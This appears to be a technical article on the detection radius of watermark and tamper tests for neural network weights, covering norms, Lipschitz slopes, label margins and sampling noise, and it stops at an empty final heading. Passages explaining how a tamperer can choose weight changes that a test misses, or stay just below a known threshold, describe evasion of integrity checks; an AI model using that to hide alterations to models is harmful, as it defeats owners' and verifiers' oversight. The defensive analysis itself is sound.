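# Detection radius: how large a change to a neural network's weights must be before a watermark or tamper test registers it

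## Watermarks, tamper tests and the size of a weight change

The detection radius of a tamper test is the size of change to a neural network's weights above which the test always raises an alarm, or raises one with a stated probability. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by, which are set during training. Together with the network's fixed layout, they determine everything it does. A small image classifier may have a few hundred thousand weights, and a large language model may have hundreds of billions.

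Someone who alters a network's weights alters its behaviour, and may want to hide the change. Gao, Cheng and Yin (2024), in *A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking*, describe a road-sign classifier with a backdoor that makes it mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign when a special trigger appears on the sign. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, focus more on companies that host models for others. Such a company could downgrade the service or bias the model, and its customers cannot inspect the model to check. A tamper test is meant for both situations. It compares the network with a trusted reference, reduces the difference to a number, and raises an alarm when that number passes a threshold.

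### Three ways to measure a change

Written one after another, the weights of the reference form a vector w of d numbers. If the network under test has weights w′, the weight change is δ = w′ − w, which is again a list of d numbers. To call one change larger than another, a single figure has to stand for the whole list, and three figures are in common use:

- the Euclidean length, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²);
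- the largest entry, meaning the biggest |δᵢ|;
- the count of entries that are not zero.

Different measures of the size of a weight change can disagree widely. In a network with a million weights, adding 0.001 to every weight gives a change of Euclidean length 1, and so does adding 1 to a single weight. The largest entry of the change is 0.001 in the first case and 1 in the second, while the number of changed weights falls from a million to one. In general, the Euclidean length is at least the largest entry and at most the largest entry times the square root of the number of changed weights. A guarantee stated in either Euclidean length or largest entry therefore carries over to the other, but it may weaken by a factor of √d, where d is the number of weights in the network. That factor is 1,000 here and 100,000 for a model with ten billion weights.

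Work on tampering uses all three measures. Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, state their guarantee in Euclidean length. *TamperNN* (2019) describes a procedure that shifts every weight at random by up to ±ε, which limits the largest entry of the change, and keeps the inputs whose labels flip as test inputs. *VerIDeep* (2018) measures a change by how many weights it alters. On a single-layer network that recognises 40 faces, its test caught more than 95% of alterations that touched 1% of the weights. This result doesn't specify how far those weights moved, so it cannot be converted into a Euclidean radius.

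### Watermarks and fingerprints

A watermark is information that an owner deliberately puts into a network. A *robust* watermark serves as proof of ownership, so its detection radius should be large enough that the mark is still readable after a thief has trained the stolen network further or cut parts of it away. A *fragile* watermark serves as evidence of tampering, so its radius should be small enough that the slightest modification breaks it. Gao and colleagues trace robust watermarks for neural networks to 2017 and fragile ones to 2019.

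*Semi-fragile* marks, which came later still, are meant to survive processing that the owner permits and break under an attack. Gao and colleagues credit a 2024 scheme with bringing the idea to neural networks. It allows light operations such as pruning but treats a backdoor as tampering. They note that its designers have trouble finding training settings that separate benign from malicious changes in every situation. This difficulty is to be expected, because benign and malicious changes can be the same size.

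A fingerprint identifies a network without altering it. A 2026 specification from MPAI, a standards body for AI-based data coding, therefore calls fingerprinting passive, and calls watermarking active because it changes the weights. MPAI's fingerprints are data extracted from the weights. In work on tamper detection, "fingerprint" more often means a set of probes, which are inputs a verifier sends to the model, together with the reference model's answers to them. Gao and colleagues also classify such probe sets as fragile watermarks, although nothing is embedded in the model, so a paper on "fragile watermarking" does not necessarily involve changing the weights.

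### What the verifier can see

A verifier with *white-box* access can read the network's weights and perhaps its intermediate values, while one with *black-box* access sees only inputs and outputs. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (Li, Wang and Barni, 2021) relates the access needed to the type of watermark. A static watermark is stored in the values of the weights, so reading it requires white-box access. A dynamic watermark appears in the network's response to particular inputs, and black-box access is enough to read it if it appears in the final output.

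Some black-box services return a probability for each possible answer, but many deployed models return only the top label, as *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models* points out. This withholds most of the information a verifier would want. Suppose the reference model gives a picture 0.62 for "cat" and 0.38 for "dog", and a tampered copy gives 0.55 and 0.45. A verifier who receives probabilities sees a shift of 0.07, while one who receives only labels sees "cat" both times. The same weight change can therefore lie well outside the detection radius of a test that uses probabilities but inside that of an otherwise identical test that uses only labels.

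### Embedding, tampering and harmless change

In discussions of watermarks, "the change to the weights" has at least three meanings, which are easy to confuse.

The owner makes the first change, to embed the mark. Its size would naturally be measured from the unmarked network, but that network may never have existed. Li and colleagues explain that owners usually embed a mark during training, by adding a term to the loss function (the quantity that training reduces), which leaves no unmarked original for comparison. Some fragile schemes write to the weights directly. Gao and colleagues list one that writes 20 bits of information into each 32-bit weight, so its embedding change has a definite size.

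A tamperer starts from the finished network, which already contains the watermark, and changes its weights by δ. The detection radius concerns the size of δ. The size of the earlier change that embedded the watermark does not determine how large δ must be to erase the watermark or trigger an alarm.

Harmless changes, like tampering, start from the finished network, which makes the two hard to tell apart. MPAI defines the usual ones. *Fine-tuning* resumes training for more passes through the data, *pruning* sets the weights with the smallest absolute values to zero, and *quantization* stores the weights with fewer bits. An owner may do any of these to save memory or adapt the model to a new task, and a thief may do the same to remove a watermark. In MPAI's specification, anyone who modifies a watermarked network has the role of "Attacker", including intended users.

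A test cannot distinguish rounding from tampering by the size of the weight change alone. If a million weights are rounded to the nearest 0.01, the root-mean-square change per weight is about 0.003, and the Euclidean length of the whole change is about 2.9. A tamperer who moves a hundred well-chosen weights by 0.1 each makes a change of length 1. Any test with a threshold on Euclidean length high enough to accept the rounding will also accept the tampering.

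### Thresholds, false alarms and misses

Suppose a verifier sends one probe to a model and the reference answer is a score of 0.700. The score wobbles a little from run to run, with a standard deviation σ of 0.01 and the bell-shaped normal distribution. The verifier raises an alarm when the new score differs from 0.700 by more than the alarm threshold T. Now let a tamperer change the weights so that the average score becomes 0.730. An untouched model sometimes triggers the alarm by bad luck, and the changed one sometimes escapes it:

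| Threshold T | False-alarm rate (untouched model) | Miss rate (changed model) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 31.7% | 2.3% |
| 0.02 | 4.6% | 15.9% |
| 0.03 | 0.3% | 50% |

No row has both a low false-alarm rate and a low miss rate. Running the test daily on an unchanged model gives about 17 false alarms a year with T = 0.02 and about one with T = 0.03. But with T = 0.03, the test misses the change in half of all checks on the changed model. The usual approach is to fix a tolerable false-alarm rate and accept the resulting miss rate. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (2026) sets its threshold this way for navigation, where a false alarm interrupts the service and a miss can cause an accident. A detection radius is therefore incomplete without both error rates, because the same shift of 0.03 in the example counts as detectable at one threshold but is missed half the time at another.

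Gao and colleagues call sensitivity, meaning how well a fragile mark detects slight changes, the most important measure of such a mark. Papers typically test it by fine-tuning, pruning or quantizing a model, or planting a backdoor in it, and checking whether the mark registers the change. A high detection rate against these four kinds of attack doesn't show that the mark would detect every change of the same size. For calculating a radius, it is more useful to define sensitivity narrowly as how far the measured quantity moves per unit of weight change in a given direction.

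### The cryptographic hash as a baseline

A verifier who can read the exact weights doesn't need most of these methods and can use a cryptographic hash function instead, which turns a file of any length into a short string of bits called a digest. NIST, the US standards institute, states in its Secure Hash Standard that any change to a message will "with a very high probability" change its digest, and that finding two messages with the same digest is computationally infeasible. The owner publishes the digest of the reference weights, and the verifier compares it with the digest of the file at hand, without needing a copy of the reference weights. Identical files always have the same digest, so there are no false alarms. For a weight between 1 and 2 in the common 32-bit format, flipping the last bit changes the weight by about 0.0000001, and the hash detects this as reliably as it detects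 a different model.

A detection radius matters when the verifier cannot compare the weights directly, most obviously when it cannot read them. Asking the host for a hash of the weights does not help much, because a dishonest host can hash the right file and run a different one. Jin and colleagues address this with a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose results outsiders can authenticate. The environment keeps the weights hidden from the customer, recomputes randomly chosen pieces of the work, and reports whether the results match what the host recorded.

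Their system also has to handle arithmetic that isn't exactly reproducible. Two chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round differently, so honest recomputation gives slightly different results, and a hash of those results would raise a false alarm every time. Jin and colleagues therefore use hashes only for stored data, and check recomputed values against a threshold on the relative Euclidean error. When they checked a model running in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, the honest errors were too large for a meaningful guarantee and left a gap that an attacker could exploit. With 32-bit numbers, the errors were three to four orders of magnitude smaller. *Sensitive Samples Revisited* (2021) also sets its threshold above the harmless rounding differences, and reports that these were far smaller than the differences its attacks produced. This is reassuring for the attacks it tested,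 but less so for an attacker who knows the threshold and stays below it.

A tamper test may also need to accept permitted changes. MPAI counts data as uncompromised if any modifications still allow its intended use. A hash can't test for this, because quantization alone alters nearly every weight. If the owner permits only a few versions, publishing a digest of each solves the problem, but this is impractical when customers may fine-tune the model as they like.

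### "Detection radius" and its neighbours

"Detection radius" is not a settled term, and no particular paper seems to have introduced it for network weights. The closest relative is the "detectability radius" in *Can we spot a fake?* (Mendelson, Paouris and Vershynin, 2024), which concerns altered data. In that paper's model, an adversary sees a data point drawn from a normal distribution and adds a vector of scale r, chosen from a fixed set of "tricks". The detectability radius is the largest r at which no test can both accept genuine data at least 90% of the time and accept altered data at most 10% of the time. *Focused Width in Adversarial Fake Detection* (Huang, 2026) keeps this definition and disproves a conjecture of Mendelson and colleagues about which geometric quantity determines the radius. In both papers the natural variation of the data helps hide the change, whereas a network's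 reference weights are fixed, so any noise in a tamper test comes from the network's answers.

Statisticians have an older term, the *separation radius*. *Minimax Signal Detection Under Weak Noise Assumptions* (2016) defines a test's separation radius as the smallest size of signal that the test can tell from pure noise at prescribed rates of false alarms and misses. The *minimax* separation radius is the smallest that any test could achieve, and "separation radius" alone usually means this one. It also depends on how size is measured. *Sparse Signal Detection in Heteroscedastic Gaussian Sequence Models* (2022) defines it for a chosen norm and a limit on the number of non-zero entries. *On the geometry of Gaussian Mean Shift Detection* (2026) uses the term "critical radius". Surveyors use "minimal detectable bias", which *When to Trust the BIM* (2026) distinguishes from the ability to identify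 which fault occurred.

A *certified radius* is a size of weight change below which a watermark is guaranteed to remain. Bansal and colleagues prove such a radius for their watermark, measured in Euclidean distance. Beyond it, the mark may or may not survive. For a test that raises an alarm when the mark is gone, the certified radius is a *no-alarm radius*, a size below which no weight change can trigger the alarm. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) has a counterpart for altered inputs, an "absorption radius" below which a change leaves no trace after rounding. The *guaranteed detection radius*, by contrast, is the size above which every weight change in a stated class triggers the alarm, with a stated probability. It can be much larger than the no-alarm radius of the same test. Whether a change between the two sizes triggers the alarm depends on the change's direction.

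## From sensitivity and threshold to a radius

The no-alarm radius and the guaranteed detection radius are each the alarm threshold divided by a slope, but the slope is different for each. The derivation is simplest for a model that always gives the same answer to the same probe. The next section adds noise and repeated samples.

Suppose a verifier sends k probes to the reference model, which has weights w, and writes the answers into one vector, F(w). The same probes sent to a model with weights w + δ produce F(w + δ). The measured difference is the Euclidean length ‖F(w + δ) − F(w)‖, and the test raises an alarm when this difference exceeds T.

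### A ceiling and a floor on sensitivity

Assume first that no weight change moves the outputs by more than L times its own size:

‖F(w + δ) − F(w)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖

A number L with this property is a *Lipschitz constant*. T/L is then a no-alarm radius, because a weight change of size T/L or less moves the outputs by at most L × T/L = T, which is not enough to trigger an alarm.

Now assume instead that every weight change moves the outputs by at least s times its own size, where s is greater than zero:

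‖F(w + δ) − F(w)‖ ≥ s‖δ‖

Any change larger than T/s then moves the outputs by more than T and triggers the alarm, which makes T/s a guaranteed detection radius.

L is an upper bound on sensitivity and s is a lower bound, and knowing L doesn't help to find s. If a model's answers to the probes did not depend on its weights at all, every positive L would satisfy the first inequality, yet no test with those probes would ever detect a change. A verifier who knows only L can conclude from an alarm that the weights have moved by more than T/L, but can conclude nothing if there is no alarm. The verifier needs a positive s to conclude from the absence of an alarm that the weights have moved by at most T/s.

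This is easy to overlook because researchers who study robustness have developed many ways to bound L. They want L to be small, so that small disturbances have small effects. But a small L, if anything, makes tampering harder to detect, and even a large L guarantees only that some direction might be sensitive.

### A network with two weights

Take a model with two weights, w₁ and w₂, whose output for a probe (x₁, x₂) is x₁w₁ + x₂w₂. The verifier uses the probes (3, 4) and (0, 1), with T = 0.1. A weight change (δ₁, δ₂) changes the first output by 3δ₁ + 4δ₂ and the second by δ₂, whatever the original weights were.

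The Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, has the rows (3, 4) and (0, 1). Its largest and smallest singular values are the most and the least by which it can stretch a vector of length 1, so they are the best possible L and s. Their squares are the solutions of λ² − 26λ + 9 = 0, which are 25.65 and 0.35. This gives L ≈ 5.06 and s ≈ 0.59, and the two radii are

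- no-alarm radius: 0.1/5.06 ≈ 0.020
- guaranteed detection radius: 0.1/0.59 ≈ 0.169

For changes between these sizes, the direction determines whether the test registers them. A change of length 0.15 in the most sensitive direction, roughly (0.58, 0.81), moves the outputs by 0.76, more than seven times the threshold. A change of the same length in the direction (0.81, −0.58) moves them by only 0.089, so the test doesn't register it. Here, the increase in w₁ and the decrease in w₂ almost cancel in the first answer, and the second answer moves too little to make up for it.

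With the first probe alone, the cancellation can be exact. Adding 4 to w₁ and subtracting 3 from w₂ changes the answer by 3 × 4 − 4 × 3 = 0, and so does any multiple of that change. Then s is zero and the guaranteed detection radius is infinite, although L is still 5 and the no-alarm radius 0.020. Adding the second probe hardly affects the no-alarm radius but reduces the guaranteed detection radius from infinity to 0.169. If a test's answers contain fewer numbers than the model has weights, there is always some direction in which changing the weights has no first-order effect on the answers. This is the normal situation for large networks, and a later section covers it.

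A better second probe would be (4, −3), which responds most strongly to the changes that the first probe misses. Both singular values are then 5, and both radii are 0.020.

The detection radius also depends on how the verifier combines the answers. If the test with the original two probes raised an alarm only when at least one answer moved by more than 0.1, the change (0.167, −0.1) would move both answers by exactly 0.1. Its length is 0.194, so the guaranteed detection radius would grow from 0.169 to 0.194 with the same probes and nominal threshold.

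If the owner wants to permit every change up to length r, the threshold must be at least L × r, so the guaranteed detection radius is at least (L/s) × r. Changing the threshold doesn't change the ratio L/s, which is about 8.5 for the original pair of probes. In the earlier example, rounding a million weights produced a change of length 2.9. If a test on that network had the same ratio and accepted every change of that length, it would guarantee detection only beyond a length of about 25.

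### Where the two slopes hold

In the two-weight model, the slopes are the same everywhere. A real network multiplies weights from different layers together, so its sensitivity to one weight depends on the values of the others. The simplest example is a two-layer network whose layers share a single weight w, so its output for input 1 is w². The slope of w² is 2w, which grows without limit, so no single L works for all w. If w stays between −B and B, however, L = 2B works.

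For ordinary networks, *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) proves that the map from weights to outputs is also Lipschitz on any bounded set of weights. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) derives an explicit constant for weights of absolute value at most B by changing one set of weights into another, one entry at a time, and adding up the effects. Each later layer can multiply the effect of a single altered weight by the layer's width times B, so the constant grows very quickly with depth.

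For a tamper test, L must hold over the whole region that the weight change might cross. If a verifier has established L only within distance R of the reference weights, the no-alarm radius is the smaller of R and T/L.

A floor s can fail even on a bounded set. In the network with output w², moving the weight from 1 to −1 is a change of size 2, but the output stays the same for every input. *How degenerate is the parametrization of neural networks* (2019) studies *inverse stability*, the property that networks computing nearly the same function must have nearly the same weights, or at least weights close to some equivalent set. The paper explains why this property fails when the difference between functions is measured by the largest difference in output. According to *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* (2018), the outputs of a sequence of networks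 can even shrink towards zero while every set of weights that could produce them grows without bound.

Both papers compare outputs over a whole region of inputs, so their negative results would apply even to a verifier with unlimited probes. More probes can raise s near the reference weights, as in the two-weight example, but they can't create a floor for s that holds everywhere.

Mathematicians call floors of this kind *lower Lipschitz bounds*. *Optimal lower Lipschitz bounds for ReLU layers, saturation, and phase retrieval* (2025) derives them for a single layer with the common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The bounds concern changes to the layer's inputs, so they don't carry over directly to weights, but they do show one way a layer can lose sensitivity. A neuron whose value ReLU has set to zero doesn't respond to small changes, so the floor can't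 exceed the sensitivity of the active neurons alone.

### How curvature limits the guarantee

A verifier can usually compute the Jacobian at the reference weights, and could take s to be its smallest singular value. To turn this local slope into a guarantee, the verifier also has to know how fast the slope changes. Let H be a number such that the Jacobian changes by at most H for each unit of weight change. The true change in the outputs then differs from the straight-line prediction by at most H‖δ‖²/2. Writing r for the size of the weight change, the outputs move by at least

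s × r − H × r²/2

The test is certain to raise an alarm when this exceeds T. Solving the quadratic inequality shows that the guarantee covers sizes between

(s − √(s² − 2HT))/H and (s + √(s² − 2HT))/H

and that it exists only if s² is greater than 2HT. When H is close to zero, the lower limit approaches T/s and the upper limit moves off towards infinity, as it should for a linear model.

Suppose the two-weight model has the same slopes at the reference weights as before, but its outputs now curve. With s ≈ 0.59 and T = 0.1, the guarantee behaves as follows:

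| Curvature H | Alarm guaranteed from | Up to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.169 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 0.171 | 11.7 |
| 1 | 0.204 | 0.98 |
| 1.5 | 0.245 | 0.55 |
| 2 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

Curvature affects the no-alarm radius much less. It can increase the outputs' movement to at most L × r + H × r²/2, where L is now the largest singular value at the reference weights. Even with H = 2, this reduces the no-alarm radius by less than 1%. The same curvature affects the floor more because the floor depends on a slope of only 0.59, compared with 5.06 for the no-alarm radius.

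Halving the threshold T to 0.05 halves 2HT, which restores the guarantee for H = 2. In practice, noise limits how far the verifier can lower T.

In the network with output w², the upper limit reflects a real failure of detection, not just a cautious calculation. At w = 1 the slope and H are both 2, so with T = 0.1 the formula guarantees an alarm for changes between 0.051 and 1.949. A tamperer who changes w from 1 to −1 makes a change of size 2, just beyond the upper limit, and leaves the output exactly the same. Very large changes to a real network usually do alter its answers, but a first-order argument can't guarantee that they will.

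In a ReLU network, the curvature formula applies only to weight changes too small to switch any neuron on or off. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, point out that for a fixed input, the network's outputs depend smoothly on the weights as long as the same neurons stay active. If the change also affects only one layer, the dependence is exactly linear and H is zero. When a neuron switches on or off, the slope can jump, and no finite H covers the jump.

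### Tests that use only labels

When a service returns only the top label, the verifier cannot choose T. The alarm comes when the label changes, and what matters is the margin γ, the gap between the highest score and the next highest. Evans and Tanner prove that any weight change that alters the predicted class must satisfy

γ ≤ √2 × L × ‖δ‖

where L is a Lipschitz constant for the scores on that one input. The no-alarm radius of a label test with a single probe is therefore γ/(√2 × L).

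The factor √2 comes from the smallest change in the scores that closes the gap. To change the label, the top score's fall and a rival's rise must add up to at least γ. Moving each by γ/2 gives a change of Euclidean length γ/√2, and any other split gives a longer one. So the scores have to move by at least γ/√2, and the weight change can move them by at most L × ‖δ‖.

A label test in effect has a threshold of γ/√2. In the earlier example, the scores of 0.62 for "cat" and 0.38 for "dog" both have to reach 0.50 before the label can change, which is a movement of 0.17. If a verifier who receives the scores can use a threshold of 0.05, the label test's no-alarm radius is about 3.4 times as large as the score test's. With several probes, the one with the smallest γ/L determines the no-alarm radius, because the test raises an alarm as soon as any label changes.

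Evans and Tanner adapted their theorem from a 2019 result on changes to a network's *inputs*. *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (2024) states that earlier result with the same factor. The version for weights applies to any architecture and to changes spread over any number of layers. It requires a positive margin and an L that is valid for all the changes considered. If the size of a change is measured by its largest entry instead of its Euclidean length, the factor is 2 instead of √2, and L must use the same measure.

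The margin bound does not provide a guaranteed detection radius. A tamperer can change the scores greatly without changing the label, for example by making the model more confident that a cat picture shows a cat. Label tests have this additional weakness even when L is large.

### The smallest change that produces a chosen output

The margin bound rules out small changes but does not show how large a change is sufficient. Evans and Tanner answer this exactly for a more restricted problem, in which the tamperer may alter only one layer and wants the network to produce one particular set of scores.

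For a single input, let z be the numbers entering the layer and W its weight matrix. The layer produces u = Wz, and the rest of the network turns u into scores. The calculation has three steps:

1. Work backwards from the desired scores to the vector u* that the layer would have to produce.
2. Require the weight change ΔW to satisfy ΔW × z = u* − u.
3. Among all the matrices that satisfy this, take the shortest, which has length ‖u* − u‖/‖z‖.

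The shortest matrix is (u* − u)zᵀ/‖z‖². Every other solution adds a nonzero matrix that maps z to zero. This added matrix is perpendicular to the shortest solution, so it increases the length. The formula also implies that a layer is easier to alter when the numbers entering it are large, because a smaller weight change is enough.

For several inputs at once, Evans and Tanner collect the vectors z into a matrix and use its pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists for matrices of any shape. An exact solution may not exist, because one weight matrix has to produce all the requested changes. In that case, the formula returns the smallest weight change among those that come closest to producing them.

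Suppose a last layer with two classes receives the input z = (3, 4) and produces scores of 1.0 and 0.5. Nothing follows the last layer, so step 1 is trivial. To make both scores 0.75, the tamperer must change them by (−0.25, 0.25), which has length 0.354. Dividing by ‖z‖ = 5 gives a weight change of length 0.071. L is also 5 for this layer, so the margin bound is 0.5/(√2 × 5), which is also 0.071. The two theorems give the same result because (0.75, 0.75) is the nearest pair of scores at which the label can change.

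In earlier layers, they may not agree. The exact formula assumes that the rest of the network is *locally invertible*, meaning that the desired scores correspond to some nearby u*. Evans and Tanner explain that ReLU satisfies this only while the relevant neurons remain active, and that pooling, which merges neighbouring values into one, does not satisfy it at all. For pooling they substitute a workable u*, which gives a change that works but may not be the smallest. A layer wider than the output has a similar problem, because many vectors u* can lead to the same scores and some are closer than others.

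A no-alarm radius needs a lower limit on the smallest effective change, but a change that works gives only an upper limit. Fixing the target scores or restricting the tamperer to one layer also raises the calculated size. Evans and Tanner prove that allowing changes in more layers can never increase the smallest total change required, since the tamperer can always leave the extra layers unchanged. A verifier who doesn't know which layers a tamperer will alter should therefore rely on the margin bound and use the exact formula to see which layers are most exposed.

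### How the two theorems performed in experiments

Evans and Tanner checked the exact formula on a small five-layer classifier that sorts points in a plane into four classes. For one input and each layer in turn, they calculated the smallest change that would just reverse the order of the top two scores. They then looked for a change by training, with a penalty on its size, and repeated this with three strengths of penalty:

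| Layer altered | Calculated minimum | Smallest change that altered the label | Largest change that did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.421 | 0.566 | 0.043 |
| 2 | 0.198 | 0.654 | 0.126 |
| 3 | 0.151 | 0.264 | 0.130 |
| 4 | 0.104 | 0.110 | 0.090 |
| 5 | 0.105 | 0.112 | 0.091 |

All seven changes that altered the label were larger than the calculated minimum, and all eight that failed were smaller. The check is close for layers 4 and 5, where training found successful changes within 7% of the minimum. It is weak for layer 1, where no change between 0.043 and 0.566 was tried. The theorem doesn't rule out a smaller successful change, because it concerns one set of target scores, and a tamperer who only wants a different label could aim for another set.

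Their second experiment used a ten-layer linear network. They changed the target class of one training point and retrained the network with a penalty on the distance from the original weights, altering either a single layer or the first k layers together. For a single layer, the change was never smaller than the margin bound, and the two varied from layer to layer in much the same way. This is encouraging because the worst-case version of such a bound weakens exponentially with depth. As the theory predicts, the total change shrank when more layers could share it.

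They also tested the margin bound on ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, by pruning more and more of its weights. For the one image they report, the margin was 2.55 and their estimate of L was about 564, which gives a no-alarm radius of 0.0032.

| Weights set to zero | Size of change | √2 × L × size | Margin afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0020 | 1.61 | 2.55 |
| 12% | 0.0135 | 10.76 | 2.55 |
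| 16% | 0.0726 | 57.77 | 1.23 |
| 17% | 0.0914 | 72.87 | −2.83 |

The bound ruled out a new label at 10% but not at 11%. (The published change of 0.0168 at 11% is probably a misprint for 0.0068, which would fit both the published bound of 5.40 and the neighbouring rows.) The label actually changed between 16% and 17%, when the weight change was 23 to 29 times the no-alarm radius.

So for this image and this kind of change, the bound was correct but very cautious. Pruning selects weights without regard to their effect on the margin, and at 12% the margin was unchanged to two decimal places. A tamperer looking for the most sensitive direction would probably need a much smaller change, but the experiment doesn't show how much smaller.

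For the language model Phi-2, Evans and Tanner replaced the backward step of the exact formula with a linear approximation based on the Jacobian. They describe the result as a "sensitivity analysis tool rather than a formal certificate". This is accurate because the approximation does not bound the curvature.

### Why an estimated slope weakens the certificate

The value of 564 for ResNet18 is an estimate. Evans and Tanner calculated the largest singular value of the Jacobian at the reference weights, which gives the slope only at that point, and the slope could be steeper nearby. They call the resulting threshold provable "under the model and assumptions considered", and one of those assumptions is that this local value can be used in place of L.

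Their method, power iteration, starts with a random direction in weight space and repeatedly applies the Jacobian and its transpose, which turns the direction towards the most sensitive one. In the two-weight model, if the starting direction changes only w₁, the successive estimates of L are 3, 5.0636 and 5.0645. They approach the true value from below because L is the largest sensitivity of any direction. Stopping after the first estimate would give a no-alarm radius of 0.033, but the true radius is 0.020.

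Any estimate of L from sampled directions has this bias. Sampling also overestimates s, because the least sensitive direction is unlikely to be in the sample. If a verifier tests the two-weight model by changing each weight separately, the measured slopes are 4.12 and 3, which give radii of 0.024 and 0.033. The true radii are 0.020 and 0.169. Both errors make the test look better than it is. The first error can lead to false alarms on changes the owner was told were safe, and the second can lead to missed tampering.

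Similar problems arise in research on how networks respond to changes in their inputs. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025) compares two methods on networks that process sequences: random sampling and a search for the worst case. Sampling consistently gave smaller Lipschitz constants, and the gap grew with sequence length. The paper warns that the sampled constants may "misleadingly suggest low overall model sensitivity".

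More sophisticated statistics don't remove the problem. The CLEVER score estimates the largest slope from a random sample of slopes, using extreme value theory, the statistics of rare maxima. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reports Ian Goodfellow's objection that this only approximates the robustness bound. The approximation can be too high, which would make a certificate based on it false.

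In *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) certify that a robot's planned movements will avoid obstacles, given a Lipschitz constant for the simulator's error. Their method first checks the constant against observations of the real system. Two observations that differ by too much can refute the constant, but agreement doesn't show that it holds between the observed points. In one experiment, they deliberately supplied a constant 31.7 times too small. It passed the check, and the method certified a plan that ran into the obstacle. When they halved that constant, the check rejected it in only 9 of 140 conditions. Underestimating the Lipschitz constant by a factor of 31.7 in a tamper test would make the no-alarm radius 31.7 times too large.

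The alternative to sampling is to calculate an upper bound on L. An exact value is usually impractical to compute. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) notes that computing even the local constant for changes to the input is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. Upper bounds are easier. For changes to the weights, *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) derives one from the weight matrices, measuring the size of a change by its largest entry. If each weight in the last layer moves by at most ε, the margin shrinks by at most 2ε times the sum of the absolute values entering that layer. In the example with z = (3, 4) and a margin of 0.5, that sum is 7, so the label is safe as long as no last-layer weight moves by more than about 0.036.

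For an earlier layer, each later hidden layer multiplies the bound by the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of its matrix. If that sum is 10 in each of five later layers, the bound becomes 100,000 times looser. Evans and Tanner call these bounds far less precise than their own formula, because the bounds assume the worst case at every layer at once. The bounds are valid without sampling, but a verifier who needs a certificate may have to accept a no-alarm radius far smaller than the true one.

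## How the number of samples changes the radius

If a model's answers vary at random, a verifier can send the same probe several times and average the answers. For a weight change in a known direction, the detection radius then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples, so halving the radius takes four times as many samples.

### From error rates to a radius

Take the earlier probe with a reference score of 0.700 and a standard deviation σ of 0.01 from run to run. The average of n independent answers has a standard deviation of only σ/√n. Suppose the verifier knows that the tampering in question would raise the score, and so raises an alarm only when the average is more than T above 0.700. The radius follows in three steps:

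1. The false-alarm rate α fixes the threshold. An untouched model's average exceeds 0.700 by more than z_α × σ/√n with probability α, so T has to equal this amount. Here z_α is a quantile of the normal distribution, equal to 1.645 for a rate of 5%.
2. The miss rate β fixes how far beyond the threshold the changed model's mean score has to lie, which is z_β × σ/√n.
3. If the score moves by j per unit of weight change in the known direction, dividing the sum of these two distances by j gives the size of the weight change.

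The result is

radius = (z_α + z_β) × σ / (j × √n)

The z_α term is a threshold divided by a slope, as in the previous section, and the z_β term is a margin for samples that happen to understate the change.

If both error rates are 5%, z_α + z_β is 3.29. The smallest shift in the score that the verifier can reliably detect is then 0.033 with one sample, 0.016 with four and 0.0033 with 100. Lowering the error rates takes far fewer extra samples than shrinking the radius. Reducing both rates from 5% to 1% raises the sum to 4.65, so keeping the same radius takes twice as many samples, while reducing the radius to a fifth of its size takes 25 times as many.

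### Signal and noise in a language model

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually picking each token at random from a probability distribution. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) consider a verifier who sends one prompt n times and records only the first token of each response. The weights change from θ to θ + εh, where h is a direction of length 1 and ε is the size of the change.

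Their first theorem lets the change shrink as the samples accumulate, with ε = s/√n for a fixed s. At this rate, detection becomes neither certain nor hopeless as n grows. Among all tests with false-alarm rate α, the best one has a miss rate that approaches

Φ(z_α − s × SNR)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio in direction h. Setting this miss rate equal to β gives s × SNR = z_α + z_β. Since ε = s/√n,

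radius = (z_α + z_β) / (√n × SNR)

This is the earlier formula with SNR in place of j/σ. The proof uses the fact that the best test looks at the ratio of the observed tokens' probabilities under the two models. For large n, the logarithm of this ratio follows a normal distribution whichever model produced the tokens. The two distributions have the same standard deviation, and their means are s × SNR standard deviations apart.

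No other test on the same tokens can have a smaller radius in this direction. The radius is larger for a verifier who doesn't know the direction, as the next section explains. Having to estimate the reference distribution from n₀ samples also multiplies the radius by about √(1 + n/n₀), a 41% increase when n₀ equals n.

The signal-to-noise ratio combines the Jacobian J of the token probabilities with the randomness of sampling:

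SNR² = (Jh)ᵀ F⁻¹ (Jh)

The vector Jh gives the rate at which each probability changes as the weights change, and F is the covariance matrix of a single sampled token. The inverse of F gives more weight to probabilities whose estimates have less sampling noise. For example, a shift of 0.01 is 0.02 standard deviations of a single sample if the token has probability 0.5, but 0.1 standard deviations if it has probability 0.01, so detecting the shift in the rarer token takes 1/25 as many samples.

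Chauvin and colleagues rewrite this ratio in terms of the *temperature* τ, a setting that many services let the user choose. The model calculates a score for every token, divides the scores by τ, and converts the results into probabilities, so a low temperature makes the top-scoring token more likely. The rewritten SNR² is the variance of the score changes across tokens, weighted by the tokens' probabilities and divided by τ². If a weight change raises every score equally, this variance is zero and no number of samples will reveal the change.

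### A choice between two tokens

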